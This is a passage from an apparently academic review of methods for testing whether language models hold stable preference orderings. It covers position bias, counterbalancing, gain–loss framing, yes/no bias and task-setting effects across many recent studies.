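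The person who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but cannot rank either against pistachio, might choose at random when she cannot rank the options. She would then take mint with chips over plain mint every time, and take pistachio half the time against either. These choices violate SST in almost the same way as the traveller's. Small improvements to the options can distinguish her case from the traveller's, just as they distinguish a gap in preferences from indifference.

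Someone with incomplete preferences can choose in a cycle if she uses an irrelevant feature to decide between options she cannot rank. Suppose she prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint but cannot rank pistachio against either, so in those cases she takes the flavour with the shorter name. She then picks mint over pistachio, pistachio over mint with chocolate chips, and mint with chocolate chips over mint. Michael Mandler argued in 2005 that an agent with incomplete preferences can choose intransitively without making a series of trades that leaves it with something worse than it started with.

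Gaps in a ranking can also break regularity. If she cannot rank pistachio, mint with chips and mint with a wafer, and picks among them at random, she takes pistachio a third of the time. Suppose the menu then gains mint with both chips and a wafer, which she prefers to the other two mints but cannot rank against pistachio. She now picks only between pistachio and the new option, so pistachio's share rises to a half. Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella proposed a different cause in 2015. In their model, one option on the menu acts as a reference point, and the chooser considers only options that improve on it. A decoy that serves as the reference point can then favour the option that beats it, although the chooser still uses a complete ranking to pick from what remains.

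Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, treat instability itself as incompleteness. They count a preference only if it stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context. They argue that people's answers change systematically, so random error in expressing complete preferences would not explain the changes. In one study they cite, people compared a full clean-up of a polluted beach for $750,000 a year with a partial clean-up for $250,000. When asked to choose, 48% took the full clean-up. Others were asked to name a figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and their answers implied that only 12% preferred the full clean-up.

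That answer rules out purely random error, but not a complete ordering with a systematic bias. Cailloux and Destercke's definition would count GPT-4o's repeated "A" answers as incompleteness, even if a dollar more would settle the choice. The definition classifies the behaviour but doesn't identify its cause.

### Preferences made up on the spot

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no ready-made preference and build one when asked, using whatever method the question suggests. Asking for a choice draws attention to the most important feature, such as a clean beach, while asking for a price draws attention to money. The economist Charles Plott proposed instead, in 1996, that people do have underlying preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to discover them, so early choices are erratic and later ones more stable.

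The idea that a policy constructs its preferences when it chooses is compatible with every kind of violation unless we specify how it constructs them. One candidate method is the lexicographic semiorder, which Amos Tversky proposed in 1969 to explain cycles in human choices between gambles. The chooser takes the larger prize unless the chances of winning are far apart, in which case it takes the better chance. In one of Tversky's sets, the gambles run in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The rule favours the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but can favour the better chance between the first and last, which produces a cycle.

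In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave such gambles to 20 language models. In 6,000 sets of three gambles, they found 222 cycles in the direction the rule predicts and 108 in the opposite direction. The imbalance suggests that random error was not the only cause. But cycles were uncommon, and one model, Qwen 3 30B, produced 54 of the 222 in the predicted direction. Song and colleagues note that their test describes the models' outputs and cannot show how the models produced them.

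Song and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on Plott's view. They had twelve models answer the questions again with a record of their ten most recent choices in the prompt. They then checked whether the choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that the majority choices form no cycle. The models passed in about 23 of 30 conditions without the record and in about 11 with it, so this kind of experience did not help them settle on an ordering. The result also depended heavily on the order of the questions.

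This is only a weak test of Plott's hypothesis. The models saw their earlier choices but not the outcomes, so they had no feedback to learn from. A run of recorded "A" answers may also simply have prompted another "A". Even if a policy's choices became consistent, it might have constructed its ordering in the process rather than discovered it. Evidence for discovery would require policies that start from different questions or frames to reach the same ordering.

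### Whether to assume an ordering behind the errors

Many behavioural economists remove what they regard as errors from people's inconsistent choices and call the remainder their true preferences. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this assumes a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that a faulty psychology distorts. They saw no reason in psychology to expect such an agent. They imagined someone with unlimited attention, knowledge and self-control who still wants cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria display and fruit when the fruit is at the front. This person has made no mistake in reasoning that an economist could correct.

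The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended the practice in a reply the same year. He argued that an economist can correct choices for evident mistakes, such as false beliefs, without believing in an inner rational agent.

The objection applies directly to noisy access. Calling GPT-4o's preference for the letter A an error assumes that the model has an underlying preference ordering, which the letter obscures. Averaging over both orders of the options produces a number whether or not that preference ordering exists. Hausman's defence applies most easily when a researcher has independent grounds for calling something a mistake, as when a model miscalculates an expected value. Researchers usually have no such grounds for position bias. A forecaster can still use a preference ordering to summarise behaviour, but only if it predicts choices in frames and menus that weren't used to estimate it.

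### What each test can rule out

The table shows which patterns of choice each explanation allows. "Cycle" means that the majority choices between pairs form a loop, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The last column shows whether a change in order or wording can reverse the choice.

| Explanation | Can SST fail? | Can there be a cycle? | Can regularity fail? | Can the frame reverse the choice? |
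|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering, equal independent noise | No | No | No | Only with an added bias |
| One ordering, values estimated with help from the menu | Yes | No | Yes | Only with an added bias |
| One ordering, unfinished comparisons | Yes | No | Yes | Only if it affects which comparisons get finished |
| One ordering, patchy attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it shifts attention |
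| Mixture of orderings, fixed weights | Yes | Yes, up to 2 to 1 in every pair | No | No |
| Mixture of orderings, weights set by context | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaps settled by irrelevant features | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only across a gap |
| Preferences constructed during the choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No single violation shows whether a policy has a context-free ordering. Of the explanations in the table, a violation of SST rules out only equal noise. A violation of regularity rules out both equal noise and a fixed mixture, but it leaves three explanations in which the policy has a single ordering. Even a strong cycle is compatible with one ordering if the policy sometimes ignores an option. Researchers therefore have to combine tests and look at when violations occur, such as whether they fade as the options differ more in value.

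Passing a test can be equally weak evidence of coherent preferences, because a policy that answers every question at random, 50–50, satisfies SST, regularity and the triangle inequality. When Song and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, a model's choices fitted a mixture of orderings in an average of 28.1 out of 30 conditions, up from 25.2. They attribute the rise to higher temperatures pushing every choice towards 50–50, which makes the triangle inequality easier to satisfy without making the preferences more coherent.

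## Testing whether the order of the options decides

The simplest test for a context effect is to swap the order of the options. By asking the same question in both orders, a researcher can work out how much the model's tendency to pick an option depends on the option itself and how much on its place in the list.

### Separating an option from its place

Let Δu be the log-odds gap between the first-listed and second-listed option when X comes first, and Δu′ the same gap when Y comes first. Buchanan and Foster estimate the lean towards X as half the difference:

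Δz = ½ (Δu − Δu′)

If being listed first adds a constant bonus to an option's log-odds, Δu is X's true lead plus the bonus, and Δu′ is the bonus minus that lead. Subtracting one from the other removes the bonus.

Suppose X's true lead over Y is 0.3 and being listed first adds 1.0 to either option. When X comes first, its lead is 1.3 and it wins 79% of the time. When Y comes first, X trails by 0.7 and wins only 33% of the time. Averaging X's two leads, 1.3 and -0.7, recovers the true lead of 0.3. If X's true lead is 3.0 instead, X wins 98% of the time when listed first and 88% when listed second. The same bonus reverses the usual choice when the options are close but has little effect when they are far apart, so a reversal rate means little unless we know how close the options were.

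Averaging the two percentages can make a preference look weaker than it is. With a lead of 3.0 and a bonus of 3.0 in log-odds, X wins almost every time when listed first and half the time when listed second, for an average of 75%. Without the bonus, it would win 95% of the time. X still comes out ahead, but by less. Averaging log-odds avoids this problem but requires either token scores or draws that include both answers. If a model answers "A" in all 20 draws, the estimated log-odds are infinite and the formula can't be used.

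*DIAL* (2026) extends the correction to many items at once, for language models that grade other models' responses. Each item i has a score sᵢ, and each grading model has one order term b. The probability of choosing i over j when i comes first is σ(sᵢ − sⱼ + b), where σ converts log-odds into a probability. This requires a stronger assumption than the half-difference does, because b must be the same for every pair.

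The half-difference yields a lead on every pair for any policy, so even it can't show that a preference ordering exists. Evidence for an ordering has to come from whether the leads on different pairs are consistent with each other.

The usual swap also can't show whether a model favours the first position or the letter A, because the first option is always labelled A. Other experiments separated the two and found that position mattered more than label in their tasks. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model choosing between images still favoured the first one when two-character codes replaced the letters. When each of four images appeared in every position, the model chose the first position 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for an unbiased chooser. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models choosing from long lists still favoured early candidates when the index numbers were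 reversed.

A small average bias doesn't guarantee stable choices, because a model can favour the first option in some pairs and the second in others. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve models as graders, showing them each pair of responses in both orders. The models picked whichever response came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%, a modest net bias, but they gave the same verdict in both orders in only 64.8%.

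### The portfolio experiment

Buchanan and Foster built 170 portfolios, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. They tested seven open-weight models and five commercial ones, all answering without reasoning first. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on six indices, each named after an axiom of choice theory.

| Index | Test | A score of 1 means | Range over twelve models |
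|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two-portfolio menu | All probability falls on the permitted letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | The same portfolio as both A and B | Both letters are equally likely | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | The better portfolio is always more likely | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Three portfolios, compared in pairs | No cycles | 0.857 to 1.000 |
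| Continuity | A portfolio improves in steps, from worse than a reference portfolio to better | The lean changes sign along the way | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | Two portfolios, with and without a third that is worse than both | The odds between the original two stay the same | 0.122 to 0.920 |

A perfect completeness score is still compatible with preferential gaps.

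The transitivity scores are high, but they are based on leads after the position correction, so they show only that choices averaged over both orders mostly form a ranking. Choices in a single order may not form one. With a large enough first-place bonus, a model would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X if each pair were listed in that order. The lowest score, 0.857, belongs to Claude Haiku 4.5 and may partly reflect sampling error, since there were 25 draws per question.

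### How often place decided the choice

For the seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model chose the same place in both orders, so that the order determined which portfolio it picked. They used 180 pairs of each kind per model:

- When one portfolio dominated the other, place decided none of the 1,260 choices.
- When a higher return came with higher risk, place decided 14%, ranging from 4% for Gemma 4 31B to 20% for Qwen 3 8B.
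- When the two portfolios had equal value under the fitted utility formula, place decided 42%, ranging from 27% for Gemma 2 9B to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B.

The average corrected lead fell from 6.1 to 4.2 to 1.8 across the three kinds of pair. A lead of 1.8 corresponds to odds of about 6 to 1, so the model often favored one of two supposedly equal portfolios.

We would expect this pattern from a single preference ordering plus a position bonus, and it counts against the idea that the letter alone decides. It is weaker evidence against preferential gaps, because a policy that weighs return and risk separately has no gap when one portfolio is better on both. Gaps would appear in the trade-offs, where position also starts to matter. But if the models had a gap in every trade-off and filled it by position, position would have decided all the trade-offs rather than 14% of them.

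In 14% of Buchanan and Foster's trade-offs, the order of the list determined how much risk the client took. This contradicts their claim that position bias has no economic consequence, which they base on it appearing only when the portfolios are identical.

The order of the options affects GPT-4o's choices more when the options are similar. When the portfolios were identical, it nearly always gave the same letter, scoring 0.009 on reflexivity. But *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found little or no systematic order bias when GPT-4o chose between options that differed in price and features.

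### The bonus is not constant

Gemma 4 31B scored 0.000 on reflexivity. That score requires an average log-odds gap of more than 8 between the two letters when the portfolios are identical. On the different portfolios that Buchanan and Foster used to estimate risk aversion, the average bonus for being listed second was about 0.6. A constant bonus can't produce both figures. Gemma 4 seems to favour one letter strongly when the options are identical, but this effect mostly disappears when they differ.

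The direction of the bonus can change too. Qwen 3 8B favoured first place by about 0.3 on the selected menus and second place by about 1.0 on randomly drawn ones. The half-difference still works when the bonus varies between pairs, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair. But predicting a particular answer requires knowing the bonus for that menu.

Wording also changes how strongly a model favours the first option. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave a smaller Gemma 4 model two notes that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked it which word to use. She swapped both the order of the notes and the word each one recommended, so that any preference for a particular word would cancel out. The model favoured the first note under all ten wordings, but the strength of the effect varied fivefold, from 0.17 to 0.88 in log-odds. It was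 strongest with a wording that made the notes identical except for the recommended word.

The portfolio study has a similar result. Ministral 3 8B's reflexivity score rose from 0.09 to 0.72 when a compact list replaced the full sentences. Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.80 to 0.17 when synonyms replaced words such as "options" and "choose". Researchers therefore can't safely use a bonus measured with one template to correct answers from another.

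### What the IIA scores measure

The IIA index is 2 / (1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log-odds between two portfolios when a third, worse one is added to the menu. For a single pair, Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 would mean that the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and Gemma 4 31B's 0.122 by a factor of about 15.

These scores don't show that Llama depends less on the menu, because D is measured in log-odds and so grows when a model becomes more decisive about everything. Buchanan and Foster estimate that one percentage point of expected return, with risk held fixed in their formula, moves Gemma 4's log-odds by 1.48 and Llama 3.1 8B's by only 0.039. On that scale, the worse portfolio shifted Gemma 4's choice about as much as 1.8 points of return would, and Llama's about as much as 4.2 points would.

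Reflexivity and IIA scores have a correlation of only about 0.24 across Buchanan and Foster's twelve models, although they also suggest that sensitivity to an option's position and sensitivity to the menu go together, because models with low reflexivity tend to have low IIA scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 on reflexivity and 0.802 on IIA, while Gemma 2 9B scored 0.797 and 0.327. Correcting for order therefore doesn't replace testing what happens when an option is added to the menu.

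### Measuring and training an attitude to risk

After removing the position bonus, Buchanan and Foster fitted one formula for the value of a portfolio:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. A chooser with Qwen's β would take a portfolio with a 12% expected return and a 30% standard deviation over one with a 5% expected return and a 10% standard deviation, while a chooser with Ministral's β would take the less risky portfolio.

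The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' corrected leads. On randomly drawn menus it explained only 48% to 71%, although the estimates of β changed by at most about 12%. The models' attitude to risk is therefore fairly stable across these menus, but the formula leaves out much of how they choose.

Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to make its log-odds match a β they chose. On menus the model had not seen in training, they measured a β of 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. The model's reflexivity rose from 0.836 to 0.994 with the lower target and to 0.987 with the higher one. Its IIA score rose from 0.920 to 0.948 with the lower target but fell to 0.800 with the higher one.

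Besides teaching an attitude to risk, the training penalised any preference for a position in the menu and any change in the odds when a worse portfolio was added. An earlier version, built around the utility target, reached the same values of β but had IIA scores of only 0.587 and 0.355. Part of that drop reflects scale, because training made the model far more decisive. Still, the comparison suggests that teaching a model to rank pairs does not by itself make its odds independent of the menu. The experiment shows that developers can train this independence directly, at least for menus like those used in training.

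### Why order affects a transformer

Language models are transformers, networks that pass information between tokens through many layers. In each layer, a token takes in information only from itself and earlier tokens, a rule called causal masking. The model therefore has information about the first option when it processes the second, but not the other way around. Swapping the options changes the computation even when their content is the same.

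A prompt of three tokens shows how the asymmetry grows. Suppose that each token gives equal weight to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the three tokens have equal influence on the last position, where the model produces its answer. After two layers their shares are 61%, 28% and 11%. The first token gains because its information also arrives through the second. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the general result for a long prompt and H layers of such averaging. The influence of a point a fraction x of the way through is

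(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer this is 1 everywhere, but with more layers it grows without limit towards the start of the prompt. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) had already attributed a bias towards early tokens to causal masking.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's own information forward unchanged. If these get half the weight in the three-token example, the shares become 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token has the least influence. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove under stated conditions that causal masking shifts influence towards early tokens, while residual connections and position signals that favour nearby tokens shift it towards recent ones. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between their predictions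 and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections.

However, an option can have more influence without being favoured. If the first option simply had more influence, a good description would help it more than it would in second place, but a bad one would also hurt it more. A bonus for first place would instead help whichever option came first. Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave training out of their theory, so it can't explain why some models favour the first option and others the second.

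*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) traces multiple-choice answers to a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. These heads attend mainly to the tokens at the end of each option's text, rather than to the option letters, and copy forward the identity of the option they select. The order of the options could affect the answer by changing which of those tokens the heads select, but the experiments were about persuasion, so this is a conjecture.

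### When the average hides a fixed answer

Counterbalancing is meant to remove position bias, but it can also make that bias look like indifference. The figures below are calculated for four hypothetical policies.

| Policy | Chooses X when X is first | Chooses X when X is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leans to X by 1.0, with a first-place bonus of 5.0 | 99.8% | 1.8% | 51% |
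| Leans to X by 3.0, with a first-place bonus of 1.0 | 98% | 88% | 93% |

The first two policies have the same average, although one ignores the options and the other ignores their order. The third policy would choose X 73% of the time without the bonus, but the average nearly hides this preference. With 20 draws in each order, that policy would look much like one that always takes the first option.

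In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) use "position lock" for a model's tendency to choose the same answer letter when the options are reordered. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, such as fairness versus total benefit, with 20 draws in each order. They also computed a common measure of commitment, which is 0 if a model's choice rate, averaged over both orders, is 50% on every dilemma, and 1 if each average is 0% or 100%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "B" in 95% of draws and had the same majority letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas, yet it scored 0.06, which would normally suggest near-perfect neutrality. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 and was locked on 11 dilemmas, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.95 and was locked on none.

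Locks and scores were almost perfectly negatively correlated (r = −0.986), but this is largely built into the measure, since a locked dilemma adds almost nothing to the score. Looking at the dilemmas separately is more informative. Opus scored 0.62, far from neutral, on the seven dilemmas where its letter followed the content.

A model can appear locked by chance, since one that tossed a coin every time would have the same majority letter in both orders on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same majority letter on 9, which Won and colleagues do not count as an established lock. The split within each order helps distinguish a lock from chance, because a locked model gives almost only one letter, while a coin-tosser gives both about equally often.

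Errors in processing the answers can also create a false lock. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of its 40 answers to one dilemma, but the researchers' original program counted stray As and Bs in these refusals as choices and so recorded a lock.

How often a model was locked also depended on how the researchers accessed it and whether it could reason. Opus was locked on 61% of the dilemmas through Anthropic's command-line tool, 39% through its API, and 22% through the API with reasoning enabled. Its commitment score rose from 0.34 with the command-line tool to 0.66 with the API, with reasoning off in both cases, and stayed about the same once reasoning was enabled. DeepSeek was locked on every dilemma without reasoning and on 22% with it. Won and colleagues argue only that the low scores reflected the option letters rather than the dilemmas, and they do not treat the later figures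 as the models' true values.

Reasoning doesn't always reduce position bias. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their thinking before choosing a portfolio, the bias grew in all four, rising from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that position bias nearly vanished on benchmark questions when models used a built-in thinking mode, and was worst in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. Working out the right answer to a benchmark question gives a model a strong reason to pick that option wherever it appears, but a model choosing between two portfolios of similar value has no such reason.

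### The dispute over averaging in Utility Engineering

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders before fitting utilities. One critic pointed to cases where order affected the answer more than the options did. The critic accepted that averaging protected the paper's results, but thought the preferences must be weak at best, and at worst outweighed by rules of thumb unrelated to the outcomes.

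A defender replied that order is one of many sources of variance in the paper's Thurstone model, and that the total variance, including order effects, fell in larger models. Mazeika repeated his view that always choosing the same letter can express indifference. He added that a person forced to choose between equal options might always say "A" or might pick at random, and that Thurstone's model correctly treats both as indifference.

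The defender is right that order effects don't rule out an underlying ranking of the options. But a researcher who knows which option comes first can predict much of the variation, so order is not random noise. Treating it as noise shrinks the fitted differences in value, as when a position bonus of 3.0 turned a 95% preference into 75%. Small fitted differences may therefore reflect a large bonus rather than weak preferences.

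Mazeika's explanation, that a model falls back on one letter when it is indifferent, fits some cases well. Gemma 4's strong habit on identical portfolios looks like a fixed way of answering when there is nothing to choose between. The explanation fits Opus less well, because many of its locks on one letter disappeared when the researchers accessed the model differently. Either those locks expressed indifference and the change of access altered what the model valued, or they masked a preference it already had. Choice rates averaged across the orders can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers need to publish the rates for each order separately.

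## Testing changes of wording and setting

Researchers can swap the order of two options without changing their descriptions. They can also reword the descriptions while keeping the facts the same, or keep the question and change the task around it. These changes are closer to ordinary use than a swap is, but they can also give the model more information. A reversed choice may therefore be a reasonable response to the new prompt, or it may result from noise, bias or a switch between preference orderings.

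### Describing outcomes as gains or losses

The standard test is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, in which a disease threatens 600 people. In the gain version, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The loss version describes the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people die for certain, and under the second, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. People tend to choose the sure programme in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version.

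Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models this problem and three others like it, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. They used both wordings of each problem and randomised which option came first. The models answered without reasoning. In some runs, a model could first choose from seven cards that gave details such as cost, timing and the worst case, with a limit of two, three or four cards.

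| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |

The two safe-choice columns are for runs without cards, and the gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding. Each percentage comes from 120 runs, so the no-card gaps can't be random noise.

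A single ordering could still explain them. In two of the four problems the options have the same expected outcome, and in the other two the model has to estimate a chance of success between 10% and 50%. The options are therefore close in value, so a bias can decide the choice. We can estimate the bias by treating wording like position in a list. Llama 4 Maverick's 84% and 5% correspond to log-odds of about 1.7 and −2.9. On this rough calculation, the model favours the gamble by 0.6, and the two wordings shift the log-odds by 2.3 in opposite directions.

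A fixed bias should matter less as the options move apart in value. Most details on the cards count against the gamble, and all six gaps were smaller with two cards than with none, which fits a fixed bias. But GPT-4o-mini's safe choices under the loss wording fell from 60% with two cards to 34% with four, which a fixed bias can't explain. The cards also describe outcomes both as kept and as lost, and the runs with cards used a different prompt format, so the experiment doesn't show why most of the gaps shrank.

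The exact sentences also mattered. Chandramouli and Gernand tested two paraphrases of each original problem that kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording. Without cards, the gap differed between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A framing effect measured with one pair of prompts therefore depends partly on how those prompts are phrased.

When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could open cards, almost all of their remaining gap came from the outbreak described as "400 people will die for certain". The models may have learned a pattern from the famous original or reacted to the mention of deaths. The two descriptions may also differ in meaning. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, cites work by David Mandel showing that the framing effect in people largely disappears once researchers account for how people read the numbers. For example, someone who takes "200 are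 saved" to mean "at least 200" has a good reason to prefer the sure programme, because for that reader the two wordings describe different options.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles. They found that models trained for mathematical reasoning were nearly unaffected by gain or loss framing, while conversational models were highly sensitive to it. They count a model as consistent if it picks a gamble in the gain version as often as it rejects it in the loss version. This suits a test in which prizes become losses, since someone who wants the larger expected prize also wants to avoid the larger expected loss. But winning $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes, so a model can avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses while following a single preference ordering. A low score on this measure is therefore weak evidence against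 context-free preferences.

A change of wording can also shift the probabilities a model gives its options without changing its choice, so a test that records only choices can miss the effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev that reports a probability for each option. In an edited version of the problem, Jev chose the sure option in all 1,000 runs, whatever the wording or order. Yet the loss wording lowered the probability it gave the gamble by about 11 percentage points on average, the opposite of the usual human effect.

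### Gains and losses in advice

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether someone should take a step such as starting a treatment or making an investment. One prompt gave the chance of success, such as 80%, and the other gave the chance of not succeeding, 20%. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain.

The answer changed in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. The models also rated the step as riskier under the loss wording, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. This looks more like a bias than a switch to a different ordering, because a small rise in perceived risk would change the answer in borderline cases without turning clear recommendations into warnings.

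Zhang and colleagues also measured noise by repeating prompts. They rewrote 32 of the scenarios as conversational questions and gave each version to three models three times. Answers to the two wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time, compared with 7.1% for repeated answers to the same prompt.

They then tried two remedies. Stating both probabilities in a common form cut the share of answers that changed to 6.7%, about the noise level. This is useful, but it makes the two prompts nearly identical, so it gives little evidence about why the original wordings had different effects. The second remedy kept the original wordings and told the models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on them. The answer still changed in 22.8% of cases. If the models had only been responding to a hint in the writer's choice of words, this instruction should have removed more of the effect.

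### Turning a yes/no question round

A model that approves of an action should answer "yes" when asked whether it approves and "no" when asked whether it opposes the action. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that language models often give the same answer to both questions, far more often than people do.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a model may give such a pair of answers because it favours the word "no", the answer printed in a particular place, or agreeing with whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these causes by varying the question, the printed order and the labels independently. The study ran 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, using ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations.

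The causes differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall bias, −0.91 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull. Of this, −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 a pull towards the answer printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased, at −0.08. But when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", it had a pull of 0.42 towards whichever label stood for the affirmative answer. It therefore tended to approve when asked if it approved and to oppose when asked if it opposed. The choice of neutral labels can also matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgements.

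Huang also needed a measure of each model's view that didn't depend on yes/no answers. He asked the models to rate both courses of action on numerical scales, in 24 formats, and took the difference as the model's stance θ, from −1 to 1. He then fitted the yes/no answers with

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ again turns log-odds into a probability, m is the size of the bias and s measures how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. The sign in front of m depends on the form of the question. The bias works like the bonus for first place, so it should matter most when the stance is near zero.

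The two forms produced different answers in dilemmas where the model's stance was near zero, and the same answers where its stance was clear. Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text, which a second model classified. These decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings across configurations.

This is good evidence for noisy access, at least within each dilemma. Three ways of asking gave similar stances once Huang had removed the biases, and the biases mattered most where they should if access is noisy. But he compared only two courses of action at a time, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model's preferences form a transitive ranking. It can't rule out preferential gaps either, because a model with a gap might also give a middling rating and choose according to the wording. A numerical scale can't distinguish a gap from a tie.

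Huang's fits also show why a small framing effect can mislead. Two configurations had almost no overall bias. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had a stance near zero on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so wording could easily have changed its answers but rarely did. Gemini 3 Flash had a stance near zero on only three, and the fit suggests two sizeable biases in opposite directions that largely cancelled out.

### Acting and leaving things alone

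Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, inverted the situation as well as the question. In one scenario, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. One prompt asks whether you will have the friend do it. The other says the friend is about to do it and asks whether you will stop them. Someone who cares only about what happens to the deer should give opposite answers to the two prompts.

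Eight models did so in 44% to 84% of 218 scenarios. Gemma 3 12B answered "no" to both questions in 55% of them, choosing not to act each time, even though the deer dies in one case and lives in the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite tendency, answering "yes" to both in 23%.

These rates are not typical of moral questions in general, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated moral philosophers disagreed. Double "no" answers were a little over half as common in a random sample of their scenarios. "No" also always meant not acting, so the results can't distinguish a model that favours the word "no" from one that favours inaction. Huang's design would have detected this confound.

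A real preference for inaction counts against a ranking of outcomes only if the ranking has to ignore who caused them. Many people think ordering a death is different from failing to prevent one. If a model treats these as different outcomes, it can answer "no" twice and still be consistent.

### Giving the model a job to do

The tests so far change the wording of a standalone question, but in practice a model usually makes choices as part of a task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether preferences measured with a standalone question hold when the model is writing something.

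The researchers asked five models to compare 15 countries in pairs on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people, and two, democracy and life expectancy, had factual answers. Each question appeared alone and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script. A line before the question named the task, and a line after it told the model to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing. They asked each question 20 times in each order of the options and tested only the choices that agreed across both orders, about 80%.

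They then compared every pair of settings for each model and trait, making 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37% of these, and the share ranged from 25% for Llama 3.1 8B to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap between the average ranks of richer "Global North" and poorer "Global South" countries moved between settings by an average of 1.9 places on matters of taste, but only 0.4 places on factual traits.

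The control experiment tested only one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the setting shifted its choices significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), paraphrasing in 3 of 30 (10%) and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). At the usual threshold, about 5% of comparisons come out significant by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect. The experiment measured how often choices shifted but not how far, and it doesn't show that paraphrasing has little effect in general. Paraphrases changed the gain–loss gap by up to 50 points in Chandramouli and Gernand's problems, where the options were close in value.

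The shifts also went in the same direction in all five models. Relative to its own average, each model ranked Global South countries higher when writing a video-blog script and Global North countries higher when answering the bare question. We would expect answers to many questions to move together like this if settings select between orderings, but not if the shifts were random noise.

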